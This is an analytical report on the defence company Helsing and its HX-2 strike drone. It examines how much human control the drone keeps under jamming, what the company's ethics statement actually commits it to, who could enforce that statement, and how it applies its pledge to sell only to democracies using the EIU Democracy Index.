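# Helsing's ethics commitments and human control over its weapons

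## Helsing, its strike drones and the terms for human control

Helsing is a German defence company based in Munich. It writes artificial intelligence (AI) software for armed forces, and since the end of 2024 it has also built weapons of its own design, chiefly a small strike drone, the HX-2. The company says that it puts ethics at the core of its work, serves only democracies and keeps people in control of critical decisions. The strength of that last promise depends on what the drone can do without its operator and on the definitions of a few technical terms, which companies, armies and diplomats sometimes use differently.

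Torsten Reil, Gundbert Scherf and Niklas Köhler founded Helsing at the beginning of 2021. Scherf had been a partner at the consultancy McKinsey, responsible for aerospace and defence, and had worked in the German defence ministry under Ursula von der Leyen. According to Sifted, a news site that covers European start-ups, Reil had studied biology and started the video game company NaturalMotion, which the American publisher Zynga bought in 2014. Köhler had founded a deep-learning company, Hellsicht, which became part of Helsing.

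The founders started Helsing partly for political reasons. Scherf told journalists at a company media day in July 2025 that when the founders first met in 2020, they already believed Europe's democracies were under attack. Ukrinform's *Combat AI from Europe*, a report by the Ukrainian state news agency, gives the fullest account of that day. The founders' other reason was a view about technology, which Helsing's *Dedication To Mission* states as "Defence has become a software problem". The company's early business was therefore to use AI to improve the fighter jets, submarines and tanks that armies already owned.

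### Owners and money

Daniel Ek, the co-founder of Spotify, backed Helsing early. His investment firm, Prima Materia, put in €100 million after an initial €8.5 million in seed capital, according to Raue (2022), the law firm that advised on the deal. General Catalyst, an American venture capital firm, led larger rounds in 2023 and 2024. In June 2025 Prima Materia led a €600 million round that valued Helsing at €12 billion, according to *Defence unicorn Helsing raises €600m led by Daniel Ek’s Prima Materia* (Sraders, 2025).

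Helsing's latest funding round closed on 13 July 2026, raising $1.8 billion at a valuation of $18 billion (Helsing, 2026). That makes Helsing Europe's largest defence start-up. In *Helsing raises $1.8bn at an $18bn valuation*, Dina (2026) points out that much of the money came from JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and a Canadian pension fund, although Helsing markets its products to European governments as a source of sovereignty.

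Ek does not own Helsing, although press reports often attach his name to it. Sifted reported that Prima Materia was the largest shareholder, with 16.83%, on the list Helsing filed with the German company register in January 2025. The three founders each held between 14% and 15% through their own companies, or about 44% in total. General Catalyst had just under 12%, and the Swedish arms manufacturer Saab about 5%. Two funding rounds have since changed these shares. Helsing says it remains "predominantly European-owned" but gives no figures. Ek co-chairs the board with Tom Enders, a former chief executive of Airbus.

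### From software to weapons

The war in Ukraine made Helsing an arms manufacturer. The company was about a year old when Russia launched its full-scale invasion, and its first job for Ukraine was software that automated part of the analysis of satellite radar images. It then looked into making artillery more accurate. But according to Ukrinform, its Ukrainian partners said they more urgently needed strike drones that could reach 40 to 100 kilometres, beyond the range of ordinary artillery, and keep working under heavy jamming. Helsing created the HF-1 by putting its software into a flying-wing drone from a Ukrainian manufacturer, Terminal Autonomy. Ukraine was to receive 4,000 of them, and 1,950 had arrived by July 2025. In December 2024 Helsing unveiled the HX-2, for which it designed both the airframe and the software, and two months later it announced 6,000 of those for Ukraine. It later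 unveiled a larger, autonomous combat aircraft, the CA-1 Europa, which should make its first flight in 2027, according to Reuters' *Germany's Helsing unveils 'Europa' combat drone* (2025). In October 2026 the company moved into air defence with two interceptor missiles that cost under $100,000 a shot, according to Sprenger's *Helsing unveils interceptor missiles designed to chase Russia’s fast-flying Geran drones* (2026).

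Scherf said Helsing made the change because, although it could fit its software into older weapons, it could not do so as fast as soldiers were asking for it. The company also develops weapons with private money before any state has ordered them. Industriemagazin's *3,4 Milliarden Euro gegen die alte Rüstungsindustrie* presents this as its main break with the established arms industry. Scherf compares it to drug companies that began work on a pandemic vaccine without waiting for government contracts. The practice directly affects human control. In a traditional programme, a defence ministry first writes the requirements, including what the weapon may do by itself, but at Helsing, engineers and managers make many of those choices before a ministry becomes a customer.

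### What the HX-2 is

The HX-2 is a loitering munition, an unmanned aircraft with a warhead that flies to an area, finds or is given a target, and destroys itself by hitting it. Loitering munitions are also loosely called "strike drones" or "kamikaze drones". An artillery crew must choose an ordinary shell's aim point before firing and can't change it afterward. A loitering munition carries a camera and can circle, so a person or software can make the engagement decision, the decision to attack a particular target, long after launch.

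Helsing says the drone weighs 12 kilograms, flies up to 100 kilometres and reaches 220 km/h in its final approach. It has two sets of wings in an X shape and four electric propellers, and it carries up to 4 kilograms of payload, which can be an anti-tank, anti-structure or multi-purpose warhead. Shephard Media's *Details revealed on new UAS munition destined for Ukraine* instead lists a 4.5-kilogram warhead and a top speed of 250 km/h, and Ukrinform reports a range of up to 120 kilometres.

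The cruising speed matters more for human control than the top speed. Simon Brünjes, the Helsing vice-president who presented the drone in 2025, put it at 80 to 90 km/h. At that speed the drone takes more than an hour to reach a target 100 kilometres away. By then, a tank that a reconnaissance crew spotted at launch may have driven off, or a civilian lorry may have parked beside it, so a person or the drone's software has to check the target again.

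### The steps of an attack

Suppose a crew uses a drone of this kind to attack a tank 60 kilometres away. Soldiers call the six steps of the attack a kill chain. A reconnaissance drone spots a vehicle at the edge of a wood (find). The crew works out its exact position (fix) and follows it as it moves (track). This vehicle, and not the tractor in the next field, is then chosen as the target (select). The strike drone dives (attack), and afterwards someone checks whether the tank still works (assess).

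The debate about autonomous weapons focuses on two of these steps, selecting a target and attacking it, which are known as the critical functions. People worry much less about automation elsewhere in the chain, such as a drone finding its own way to the wood, because it does not involve choosing what to destroy.

Two pieces of software handle most of the tasks close to the critical functions, and they are easily confused. One of them, automatic target recognition, detects and classifies objects in sensor images, for example by labelling a shape in the drone's video "tank". The label is not an engagement decision, and even a correct label can mislead, because a burnt-out tank still looks like a tank. In DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026), a Ukrainian commander who flies the HX-2 near Pokrovsk says that the system can identify targets independently but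 cannot tell whether a target has already been destroyed.

Terminal guidance starts after a person or a machine has chosen the tank. The software tracks the tank's image and steers the drone into the tank over the last part of the flight, correcting the course if the tank moves, so the operator no longer has to fly. The HX-2 has both functions, according to Calibre Defence's *HX-2 strike drone in test with France, Germany and the UK*.

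### In, on and out of the loop

The same drone, with the same two pieces of software, can attack the tank under three arrangements that differ in how much say a person has.

With a human *in* the loop, the drone circles over the wood and its software marks the tank on the operator's screen. The operator looks at the picture and approves or refuses the attack. The drone cannot attack without that approval.

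With a human *on* the loop, the drone marks the tank and then attacks it by itself. The operator watches and can call off the attack.

When the human is *out of* the loop, the crew gives the drone an area and a type of target, then launches it. The drone selects a tank and hits it, and no person can approve or stop the attack.

A quick way to tell them apart is to ask what happens when the operator does nothing, perhaps because they are looking at another screen for twenty seconds.

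| Arrangement | The operator's part | If the operator does nothing | If the radio link breaks before the operator has acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Approves the attack on this tank | The tank survives | The tank survives, because no approval can arrive |
| On the loop | Watches, and can stop the attack | The drone hits the tank | The drone hits the tank, unless its makers programmed it to break off |
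| Out of the loop | None once the drone is on its way | The drone hits the tank | The drone hits the tank |

Human-on-the-loop control can be weak, as the last column shows, because the person can only veto the weapon's actions and must do so by radio. If the link fails, the weapon operates with the human out of the loop unless it has a built-in rule that makes it stop.

An operator in the loop may also be unable to stop an attack after approving it. If the link drops after approval, terminal guidance can carry the drone the rest of the way. If a bus pulls up next to the target tank in those last seconds, the operator cannot call the drone back. By the usual definition, this attack still had a human in the loop because a person approved it, and the definition does not require that they be able to cancel it.

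It also leaves open how carefully the human considered the attack before approving it. People tend to accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny, which psychologists call automation bias, and this probably gets worse as the work speeds up. Helsing's control software, Altra, is meant to let one operator run a swarm of dozens of HX-2s. If twenty of them report a tank within the same minute, the operator has three seconds for each. Every one of those attacks could have a human in the loop who gave it very little thought. Because of such worries, diplomats and campaigners in United Nations talks have long used a broader phrase, "meaningful human control", for the demand that people keep real, informed control over the use of force.

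### Why jamming pushes makers towards autonomy

All three arrangements are harder to manage when the radio fails, as it often does in Ukraine. Both armies there use jammers, transmitters that flood a frequency with noise so that a receiver cannot pick out the signal it needs. A drone depends on two such signals, and losing each one causes a very different problem.

Jamming can stop a drone from using satellite navigation to find its position. Resistance to such jamming was one of the Ukrainian government's main requirements, a source with direct knowledge told Janes, the defence publisher. The HX-2 instead uses a downward-facing camera and compares hundreds of terrain features with a map stored on board. This autonomy is limited to navigation, so the operator can still decide whether to strike the target.

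The data link carries video to the operator and commands back to the drone, so the operator's approval has to pass through it. Armies have good reason to put jammers near whatever they most want to protect, so link loss, the breaking of this connection, is most likely just when the engagement decision has to be made. The maker therefore has to choose in advance whether the drone will then abandon the attack, by turning back or landing somewhere harmless, or continue on its own.

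How much the drone does alone depends on when its link to the operator breaks. If the operator has already approved the attack, the drone needs only terminal guidance to finish it, which is how the HX-2 works. If the operator has not yet chosen a target and the drone carries on, its software searches the area, selects a tank and attacks it. The human is then out of the loop, even if the crew launched the drone intending to stay in it.

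Giving up means that the tank survives and the crew has wasted a flight, and possibly the drone. This happens more often as the enemy's jamming improves, which makes the other option more attractive to an army that is short of drones and under attack. Brünjes said that conditions on the front change about every two weeks. Jamming does not make full autonomy inevitable, though. Some drones in Ukraine trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which no jammer can block but which shortens their range. Brünjes told Ukrinform that the HX-2 flies back to the last point where it had contact, so that the operator can reassess and pick a new target.

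Ukrinform's reporter also asked Brünjes whether a drone that had lost its signal could find and strike a target by itself. "Technically, yes," he answered, but Helsing was not implementing that feature for Ukrainian forces "at this time" because it wanted the system to stay under human control. By his account, the restraint is a software choice that the company or a customer could reconsider.

In the press release launching the HX-2, Helsing (2024) promised "full electronic warfare and jamming resistance" and, in Scherf's words, "full human control and oversight". Taken strictly, these promises conflict, because an operator cannot oversee a drone that has lost its link, and a drone that needs its operator's approval does not fully resist jamming. Both can hold only if the approval gets through before the link breaks. The commander near Pokrovsk told DW that the drone he flies, like most drones,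 is vulnerable to electronic warfare.

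## What Helsing's ethics statement says and who can enforce it

Helsing's refusal to let the HX-2 pick its own targets is a company decision, so the company's written commitments matter, but there are few of them. Under the heading "Ethics" on its company page, Helsing publishes about 350 words on why democracies need AI for defence, how it chooses customers and how its staff discuss difficult cases.

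### The text, claim by claim

An outsider can hold a company to a promise only if some fact would show that the company had broken it, as a sale to country X would for "We will not sell to country X." Most sentences in Helsing's ethics statement either describe a procedure that leaves the outcome open or state an aspiration.

| Subject | What Helsing writes | Kind of claim | What an outsider would need to check it |
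|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | It has "quantitative and qualitative guidelines" for judging countries | Procedure | The guidelines and the decisions that followed from them |
| Internal ethics processes | They "must be transparent and standardised" | Procedure | Records of past cases |
| Human in the loop | The topic is "well established", but how well people scrutinise AI varies | Observation, with no promise attached | There is nothing to check |
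| Technology | It needs to be "understandable, transparent and auditable" | Aspiration | An auditor with access to the software |
| Staff | "Regular ethics workshops" give them practice with cases | Procedure | Dates, agendas and any decision that a workshop changed |
| Public debate | The company is well placed to contribute to international guidelines | Aspiration | Its public appearances and submissions |

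Helsing's claim about its customers comes closest to a promise that outsiders could check. Helsing said on its home page in May 2025 that it provided "precision mass and autonomous capabilities to democracies", and anyone could compare a list of its customers with a ranking of democracies. But the company does not name a ranking or a minimum score, or say what it would do if an existing customer stopped being democratic.

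Helsing adds that its internal processes provide accountability "both at the time and historically". That suggests somebody keeps a file on each case, which would be useful because a later board or a parliamentary inquiry could read why the company had accepted a country. Helsing does not appear to have published any of its decisions, so for now the processes it calls transparent seem to be transparent only to people inside the company.

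Helsing writes only that the human in the loop is a well-established topic, which is easy to misread as a commitment to keep one. It then says that a person's effectiveness in scrutinising AI depends on mental workload, fatigue, the design of the screen and how reliable the AI seems. This is a description of automation bias, and it is more candid than the phrase "full human control and oversight" in the HX-2 press release. Helsing says that it has to build solutions to these problems "on a daily basis", but does not describe any.

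"Auditable" could become the most useful word in the text. To audit a target recognition system, someone outside the development team would need its test results and logs, and a way to work out why it had, for example, labelled a tractor as a tank. Helsing doesn't say who should have that access, or whether anyone has it today.

Contrary Research, which profiles start-ups for investors, reports that the whole company takes part in the workshops but that the founders make the final decision on which countries may buy from Helsing. Employees may well change a founder's mind in a workshop, but they have no vote, and the published text gives them no way to appeal a decision they disagree with.

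### What the text leaves out

Helsing's ethics text contains no rule against autonomous engagement, so a drone that attacked without a human in the loop would not violate it. The text also has no list of weapons that the company will not build, no criteria for customers, no role for an outside reviewer and no consequence for a breach.

A stricter document might exist inside the company, but there is no public sign of one. Helsing does publish a formal policy on modern slavery. Its *Modern Slavery Statement* (2025) names the legal entities it covers, including Helsing SE and all its subsidiaries, and the British law they undertake to obey. Britain requires larger companies to publish such a statement, but no law requires an arms maker to publish its rules on autonomy or customers.

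Helsing's ethics section had the same wording in March 2026 as in September 2025, but the mission paragraph above it had changed. In September 2025, nine months after the launch of the HX-2, Helsing still described its work as improving "existing hardware assets". By March 2026 it had added that it also deploys "our own software-defined hardware". This change is important for human control because a company that supplies software for another firm's jet shares the decisions about what the jet may do, whereas a company that builds the whole drone decides for itself how the drone behaves when the radio link breaks.

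Other German arms makers have handled ethics differently, though not obviously better. The sensor company Hensoldt published a study with the Fraunhofer research institute IOSB on the ethics of AI in visual reconnaissance, according to Hensoldt's *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in military environments* (2025). It at least gives outsiders principles to argue with: fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. Rheinmetall, Germany's largest arms maker, hired the university ethicist Benedikt Bussmann in October 2026. Jungbauer (2026), in *KI im Krieg*, asked Bussmann whether he was a fig leaf. Bussmann agreed that ethical fig leaves exist, gave the ethics commission of the football association FIFA as an example, and said that Rheinmetall does not exist to do ethics. A study or a staff ethicist can improve a company's decisions but cannot stop a sale.

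### The argument from technological leadership

Helsing does have a reason for thinking that its work is ethical in itself, apart from any rules about how it does the work. Its home page gives the company's purpose as attaining "technological leadership" so that democratic societies can make sovereign decisions and "control their ethical standards". In the ethics text it adds that open societies which care about ethics cannot leave the development of advanced weapons to third parties. Helsing doesn't set this out in steps, but a fair reconstruction would be:

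1. Democracies should keep their use of force within their own ethical standards.
2. They need AI weapons to deter states that are building such weapons.
3. A country that depends on others for these weapons has to accept the ethical choices that others have built into them.
4. A country can avoid this dependence only by leading in the technology.
5. So democracies, and the companies able to help them, have an ethical duty to develop leading AI weapons.

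The third premise is the strongest. If an army buys a foreign drone that attacks by itself whenever it loses its link, the army can't change that behaviour without the source code. It can only refuse to fly the drone, which is hard during a war.

The fourth premise is stronger than the argument can support. To change what a drone does when it loses its link, a country needs the code and engineers who understand it. A drone built at home would do, even if it were slightly slower than the best in the world. But an army whose weapons fall far behind may lose or have to buy from abroad, so over a long enough period, staying close to the leading technology may be necessary for control.

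Government control of the technology is not sufficient, because a government still has to choose a standard and may choose a loose one. Eckert (2026) reports in *Autonome Waffen*, for the investigative newsroom Correctiv, that the German government, a Helsing customer, considers the use of weapons without human involvement possible in principle and is pressing for more leeway in international talks.

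A bigger problem is that the argument justifies too much. Its premises would be just as plausible if the strike drone were replaced with one that hunts for people by itself, and the second would be more plausible if a rival already had such a drone. The argument therefore supports building whatever an opponent builds, and any limit has to come from somewhere else. Helsing also uses "we" to mean democracies when it writes, "As democracies, we believe we have a special responsibility". But Helsing is not a democracy, and voters can't remove its founders. A duty that falls on states does not automatically fall on a company, let alone give the company a say in how states carry it out.

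Scherf has answered this by telling journalists that restraint without the ability to act is "nothing more than weakness", Ukrinform reported. Antoine Bordes, Helsing's chief scientist, made a similar case to first-year engineering students in June 2026. According to École Polytechnique's *The use of AI in the military* (2026), he said he would be delighted if nobody ever used Helsing's autonomous systems, but that other powers are developing the same technology and Europe "is not an island".

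Benjamin Tallis, a former academic and government adviser who does what Helsing calls thought leadership, went further in May 2025 at EuroDIG, a European forum on internet governance. He said he was speaking for himself. He argued that an arms race is bad but that losing one to authoritarian states would be worse, and that elected governments and their armed forces should set the limits on how they use a weapon. Digital Watch's *Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) has the transcript.

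That last point is the company's best available reply. If setting limits is parliament's job, Helsing's argument doesn't need to include any, and a private arms maker that overruled an elected government could hardly claim to be defending democracy. But if customers set all the limits, "ethics at the core" only means choosing the right customers. The reply also fits badly with how Helsing works, since its engineers decide much of a weapon's behaviour before any ministry has ordered it.

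Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, rejects the whole line of reasoning. In *On the new demise of ethics*, she describes a panel at a 2024 AI fair in Washington whose members argued, as she understood them, that responsible powers must acquire AI weapons to deter irresponsible ones and will of course use them responsibly. She calls this incoherent. That judgment seems hasty, because arming to deter is an old and intelligible policy, whether or not it works. Her criticism is stronger against the assumption that responsible powers will use the weapons responsibly. The argument gives no reason to think they will stay responsible, and, as she points out, written principles do not guarantee ethical conduct.

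A young participant at EuroDIG raised a similar worry with Tallis. She thought that precise weapons that let a democracy fight without losing its own soldiers would tempt it to use force more often, and she mentioned American drone strikes under President Obama. Tallis replied that the West's intentions and hubris were to blame there, and that Europe now faces an opponent of its own size, not a war of choice. He may be right about the present, but weapons built for this war will still be available for later ones, which may be wars of choice.

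### What Helsing's people have said about autonomy

Helsing's written ethics statement doesn't cover autonomous engagement, so readers have to infer the company's position from what its people say in public. They agree that a person approves attacks today, but disagree about why and whether this will change.

Tallis gave the most developed account. He said armies have always relied on command and control, which he defined as "the delegation of bounded autonomy to conduct particular tasks". A commander trains and tests subordinates for a task, and can trust them once they have become predictable. For many tasks, Tallis saw no significant difference between delegating to a soldier and delegating to a machine, which forces already do. A pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range delegates part of the task to a radar and a missile, and artillery crews have long fired at places they can't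 see. In his view, the change is that the results are now more precise.

The comparison is convincing for terminal guidance, because that is one narrow job that engineers can test thousands of times. It is weaker for choosing a target. A soldier ordered to stop vehicles at a crossroads can notice that one crew is trying to surrender, and can disobey the order. If he fires anyway, a court can try him. A drone's software will detect a surrender only if someone has trained it to, and no court can punish it.

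Anja Kaspersen, who spoke at the same session for the engineering association IEEE and had earlier directed United Nations disarmament work in Geneva, objected on similar grounds. Soldiers act on their commander's intent, meaning what the commander is trying to achieve. She said that this is "not a checklist or an input" but a matter of judgement as conditions change. Machine learning systems can't reason about intent in that way. They also behave differently in different settings, so a good test result in one place may not carry over to another. This affects the testing step of Tallis's scheme, which he called "training, testing, and trusting".

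Tallis answered that AI relieves commanders of routine data work, leaving them more time for the decisions that matter. He added that newer systems can explain why they reached a result, which some people cannot do. If that works, it would give Helsing's word "auditable" some substance. But he said this was "still a progressing science", and he raised, but did not settle, the possibility that an AI might give a misleading explanation. Neither speaker offered test results.

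An online participant then asked whether the state or the company that sold the software is responsible when targeting software leads an army to kill civilians. Tallis compared the company to a supplier of bullets and said that responsibility lies with political leaders, commanders and the soldiers at the front. He said Helsing wants to work with democracies because they set proper boundaries. His comparison leaves out Helsing's close work with governments and soldiers on a system's technical specifications and guardrails, which he had described a few minutes earlier. Unlike a bullet maker, a company that trains target recognition software has some part in deciding who is hit.

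Two months later, Helsing's press day included a heated discussion about keeping people involved, according to Resilience Media's *How Helsing Sees the World* (2025). Simon Brünjes said there that Helsing had decided on moral grounds not to support full autonomy. He had personally seen targets close to Ukrainian kindergartens and civilian traffic, and he wanted a person to decide in such places. But he said a full-scale war with Russia or China would be "a different question", because an opponent without such scruples might win, and "we cannot lose a war because of these ethical questions".

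Brünjes deserves credit for saying this openly, and it is the most informative statement anyone at Helsing has made on the subject. It means the restraint depends on which war is being fought. The restraint also depends on whether civilians are nearby, which his exception doesn't fully account for, since a full-scale war in the Baltic states or Poland would have kindergartens near the front too.

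Scherf sounded more absolute in an interview with *Der Spiegel* early in 2026, when Germany's parliament had not yet approved the purchase of the HX-2. According to osna.fm's *Kamikaze Drone Maker Helsing Calls for Europe to Arm NATO's Eastern Flank*, he denied that Helsing builds autonomous killing machines and said that no machine in its system makes any decision. He explained that the AI automates reconnaissance so that soldiers need not go through footage frame by frame. The claim that no machine makes any decision can't be literally true, because software that picks which frames a soldier sees also decides which ones the soldier doesn't see. It also conflicts with Tallis's whole argument, which was that machines can properly take over bounded decisions. Scherf presumably meant that no machine decides to attack.

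Bordes also told the students that AI is an aid and that the decision to open fire "must remain in human hands". He mentioned no exception for a large war. He made the only concrete design suggestion in any of these statements, that engineers can build interfaces that require several military experts to approve a decision. But when asked about armies without people, he predicted that pilots would step back and intervene "only when necessary". If that came to include the use of weapons, pilots would be on the loop, supervising the system instead of approving each use of force.

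Descriptions of Helsing's products vary as much. In October 2026 the company presented its air defence system CONTRA, which hartpunkt's *CONTRA, AD-1 Inferno und AD-2 Ambush* (2026) describes as AI-based and autonomous. Two weeks later it launched Clarity, a platform that organises battlefield information for operators to review, according to EconoTimes' *Helsing Launches Battlefield AI Platform With Human Review of Targets*. The two products do different jobs, so people can have different roles in them without contradiction, but the ethics text does not make clear which role Helsing thinks is right for which weapon.

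### Who inside the company could enforce the text

The founders can enforce the ethics statement, and at present they seem to be the only people who plainly do. They decide which countries may buy from Helsing, and together they own a large part of the company. Bordes told the students that Helsing reserves the right "internally" to choose the countries it works with. This arrangement works as long as the founders want it to, but it can't protect against them changing their minds, which is when an organisation needs written rules.

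The board could in principle overrule them, since supervising management is part of its job. But the ethics statement gives the board no specific task and names no committee or director responsible for ethics. Any work the co-chairs, Daniel Ek and Tom Enders, do on ethics is not public.

Employees may have more power than the text suggests. Helsing competes for AI researchers with the large American technology companies, and its chief operating officer, Sam Rogerson, said at the press day that these researchers want to be more than "coders for hire". Scherf has said that many of his staff come from outside the defence industry and want to be able to stand behind their products morally. Helsing writes that nearly every job candidate asks about ethics. If a few dozen leading engineers threatened to resign over an autonomous weapon, the founders would have to listen. But such a threat depends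 on the engineers knowing what the company is building and objecting to it. People who object strongly to weapons are unlikely to join, and those who do join may come to see Brünjes's exception as common sense.

### What investors want

Investors could also make their money conditional on Helsing's ethics, but Schwarz (2025), in *From blitzkrieg to blitzscaling*, thinks they are more likely to push the other way. Venture capital firms fund young companies in the hope that a few will grow enormously. About 6% of deals produce 60% of the returns. Because most investments fail or do only moderately well, the successful ones may have to return 50 or 100 times the original stake. A start-up raises new money every 12 to 18 months and needs a higher valuation each time, until the investors can sell their shares, typically within 10 to 12 years. Schwarz therefore sees growth as the real product that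 such a company provides to its backers.

Defence companies need a market to grow, and that market depends on what governments believe they need. Schwarz argues that investors and their companies therefore try to change those beliefs through lobbying, legislation and stories about future wars. Armies then begin to adopt the technology industry's values, above all speed and scale. She cites Kathleen Hicks, then the American deputy defence secretary, who told an audience of investors that "moving fast and breaking things is necessary to win wars", provided that nobody breaks the law or the constitution. In a 2026 interview, EISA's *What is...the Role of Automation in War?*, Schwarz added that investors favour weapons that also scale well as a business, and that people increasingly treat ethics as a hindrance.

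Parts of this fit Helsing well. It makes a cheap, mass-produced drone and software that can run on many other machines. It also takes part in the debate over how much of this technology Europe needs. At the press day, its staff said they had been briefed that the German army would use up to 2,000 autonomous systems a day in a full-scale war with Russia. By that estimate, sixty days of fighting would take 120,000 of them, and the army should store nearer 200,000 because Russia might destroy 40–50% of the stock in the first hours. Helsing has an interest in a high estimate because it would like to supply the drones, though the estimate may be sound. Marischka, writing for the German antimilitarist group IMI, says that start-up founders such as Scherf now give politicians and journalists their talking points, citing the "drone wall", an industry proposal for defending NATO's eastern border.

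The pressure for growth could affect human control by changing how many drones each operator supervises. If every drone needs one soldier's full attention, an army can't use more drones at a time than it has trained operators. Software that lets one person supervise dozens lifts that limit, so Helsing could sell more drones. That gives the company an incentive to build such software even if no investor demands an autonomous weapon.

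Defenders of private money reply that the old system also had faults. Helsing's managers said in 2025 that established arms companies spend around 3% on research and development, while companies like theirs spend 30–40% and leave the risk with investors instead of taxpayers. "We can't wait for government to give us R&D contracts", said Reil, who believed Russia was making or refurbishing roughly 1,500 tanks a year. His co-founder Köhler argued that Europe's small, scattered start-ups would otherwise lose to an American company with far greater resources, which would bring back the dependence that Helsing exists to prevent. Reil also said that he would never sell the company to another firm and that EU investors owned 80% of it, a figure from before the 2026 funding round.

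This answers only part of Schwarz's criticism. In *Beware the Hype*, she accepts that the times call for a rethink of defence but objects to an "uncritical embrace" of venture capital without proper regulation. European ownership determines who profits and who might interfere, but German and Swedish investors want growth as much as American ones do. By ruling out a sale to a competitor, Reil also leaves a stock market listing as the main way for early investors to cash out in full. He said in 2025 that he was not planning a listing, which would bring in shareholders who had not attended an ethics workshop.

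Schwarz's evidence comes mainly from the United States and shows only an incentive to loosen safeguards. There is no public record of Helsing's investors making the company do so. Helsing's refusal to give Ukraine an autonomous mode counts somewhat against her argument, because a country at war and under heavy jamming would be an obvious buyer for one.

### Customers as enforcers

The remaining possible enforcers are Helsing's customers, to whom Tallis and Bordes both point. "We are not the decision-makers", Bordes said of the company. Customers have the most power because a defence ministry can write a human approval step into a contract, test for it and refuse to pay if it is missing. Helsing also says that customers control the data and operations of its new Clarity platform.

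A ministry enforces its own requirements, however, and has no reason to enforce Helsing's ethics page. If the two differ, the contract takes precedence. Germany's government already regards weapons that act without human involvement as possible in principle. If it asked Helsing for one, nothing in the company's published ethics would justify a refusal. Helsing would still have the moral objection that Brünjes described, but he has said that a full-scale war with Russia, for which his company expects the German army to stockpile drones, would be a different question.

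## The pledge to serve only democracies

Helsing's choice of customers may be its most important ethical decision if customers set most of the limits on what a weapon may do. The company has promised to serve only democracies. It hasn't published its guidelines for deciding which countries qualify as democracies, so outsiders know about them only from the company's own people, mainly Torsten Reil.

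### How Helsing judges a country

Reil described the method to the podcaster Harry Stebbings in December 2024, the month in which Helsing launched the HX-2. The interview is 20VC's *Torsten Reil, Helsing Founder* (2024). A machine-made summary of it, Recall's *Torsten Reil, Helsing Founder* (2024), can't be relied on for his exact words, but it fits well with the shorter account that Contrary Research gives. Together they suggest four steps:

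1. Helsing looks up the country in the Democracy Index, a yearly ranking from the Economist Group. A country near the top is an easy yes and one near the bottom an easy no.
2. For a country in the middle, Helsing considers other things, such as a recent change of government, membership of democratic alliances and the effect that a sale would have on other democracies.
3. Staff discuss hard cases in ethics workshops. They don't have to agree, but everyone should understand the reasons for the decision.
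4. The founders decide.

The index is presumably the "quantitative" part of the guidelines in Helsing's ethics text, and the second step is the "qualitative" part. The process apparently covers products as well as countries, since Reil's recent example of a difficult decision was whether to develop software for strike drones.

The two accounts differ on Helsing's use of the index. Contrary Research writes that Helsing used it "at first" and found that it missed the grey zone between democracy and dictatorship and the moral standards a country follows in war. In Recall's summary, Reil treats the index as a starting point that Helsing was still using in late 2024. In either account, the ranking alone decides only the clear cases. Without published decisions, outsiders can't tell how often the later steps have changed the result, or in which direction.

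### How the Democracy Index works

The Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), the Economist Group's research arm, rates how democratic 167 countries and territories are on a scale from 0 to 10. It asks 60 questions about each one. Experts answer most of them, and the remaining answers come from opinion surveys. Each answer scores 0 or 1, with 0.5 possible on some questions. EIU groups the questions into five categories, converts the points in each category into a score out of ten, and averages the five scores.

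Countries that score above 8 count as full democracies and those between 6 and 8 as flawed democracies, according to The Common Sense's *Global Democracy Slide Pauses in 2025*. Those between 4 and 6 are hybrid regimes, which hold elections but typically have serious electoral fraud, weak courts and pressure on the opposition. Those below 4 are authoritarian regimes.

The table below shows how the arithmetic works for Germany, Ukraine and Romania. The category scores are from the 2024 edition, and the last row gives the newest overall scores.

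| Category | Questions | Germany | Ukraine | Romania |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electoral process and pluralism | 12 | 9.58 | 5.17 | 8.25 |
| Functioning of government | 14 | 8.21 | 2.71 | 5.36 |
| Political participation | 9 | 8.33 | 7.22 | 5.56 |
| Political culture | 8 | 8.13 | 5.00 | 3.75 |
| Civil liberties | 17 | 9.41 | 4.41 | 7.06 |
| **Overall, 2024** | 60 | 8.73 | 4.90 | 5.99 |
| **Overall, 2025** | 60 | 8.73 | 4.79 | 6.11 |

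Germany's five scores average 8.73, well within the range for a full democracy. Ukraine, whose soldiers use Helsing's drones in combat, has an average that makes it a hybrid regime, so it is not a democracy by the measure Helsing started from. Its score fell again in the latest edition, EIU's *Democracy Index 2025* (2026).

The war partly explains this. Ukraine doesn't hold national elections under martial law, and EIU deducts extra points for poor answers to a few questions, including whether voters are safe and whether foreign powers influence the government. An invaded country will struggle to score well on either. But EIU has classed Ukraine as a hybrid regime in every edition since 2011, ten years before Helsing was founded, so the company can't have taken it on as a democracy that lost its status because of the invasion.

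Romania was a borderline case. EIU's *Democracy Index 2024* (2025) ranked it highest among the hybrid regimes, with a score of 5.99, after a court annulled its presidential election. It had scored 6.45 the year before, according to Marica's *Romania downgraded to 'hybrid regime' in new democracy index*. The smallest possible improvement, half a point on one of the 17 civil liberties questions, would have added about 0.06 to the overall score and kept Romania a flawed democracy. A year later it became one again with a score of 6.11, a rise that EIU attributes to strong turnout in its last two national elections. Half a point on a single participation question would raise the score by about the same amount.

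### Why a bare cut-off would not work

Refusing every country below a set democracy score would be a simple rule for Helsing, but any cutoff would produce odd results.

A cutoff score of 8 would admit only the 26 full democracies. It would exclude Poland, Latvia and Lithuania, three of the NATO members most exposed to a Russian attack, along with Belgium, Italy and the United States. France would have failed in 2024, with 7.99, and passed in 2025, with 8.05. A company with a French subsidiary can hardly stop and restart its work there over a difference of 0.06 points.

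A threshold of 6 seems more natural, since it separates the countries the EIU calls democracies from the rest. It would admit 74 countries and still exclude Ukraine. For a year, it would also have excluded Romania, a NATO and EU member that borders Ukraine, but not Hungary (6.58), Serbia (6.30) or Singapore (6.18).

Helsing would have to lower the minimum score to 4.79 for Ukraine to qualify. Ninety-two countries and territories score higher, including Tanzania, Morocco and Hong Kong, where Beijing has the final say.

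The index also isn't designed to measure how a state conducts its wars. It rates how a state treats its own citizens, and a state can hold free elections and still fight a war brutally. Israel scores 7.80, above the United States and Poland, and its score did not change between 2023 and 2025, the years of the war in Gaza. According to Recall, the podcast conversation turned to Israel as an example of how quickly opinion about a conflict can shift and how hard it can be to say who is right. A buyer's conduct in war is the second gap that Contrary Research mentions. For an arms company it is probably the more serious one, because the customer will use the product on people who can't vote in the customer's elections.

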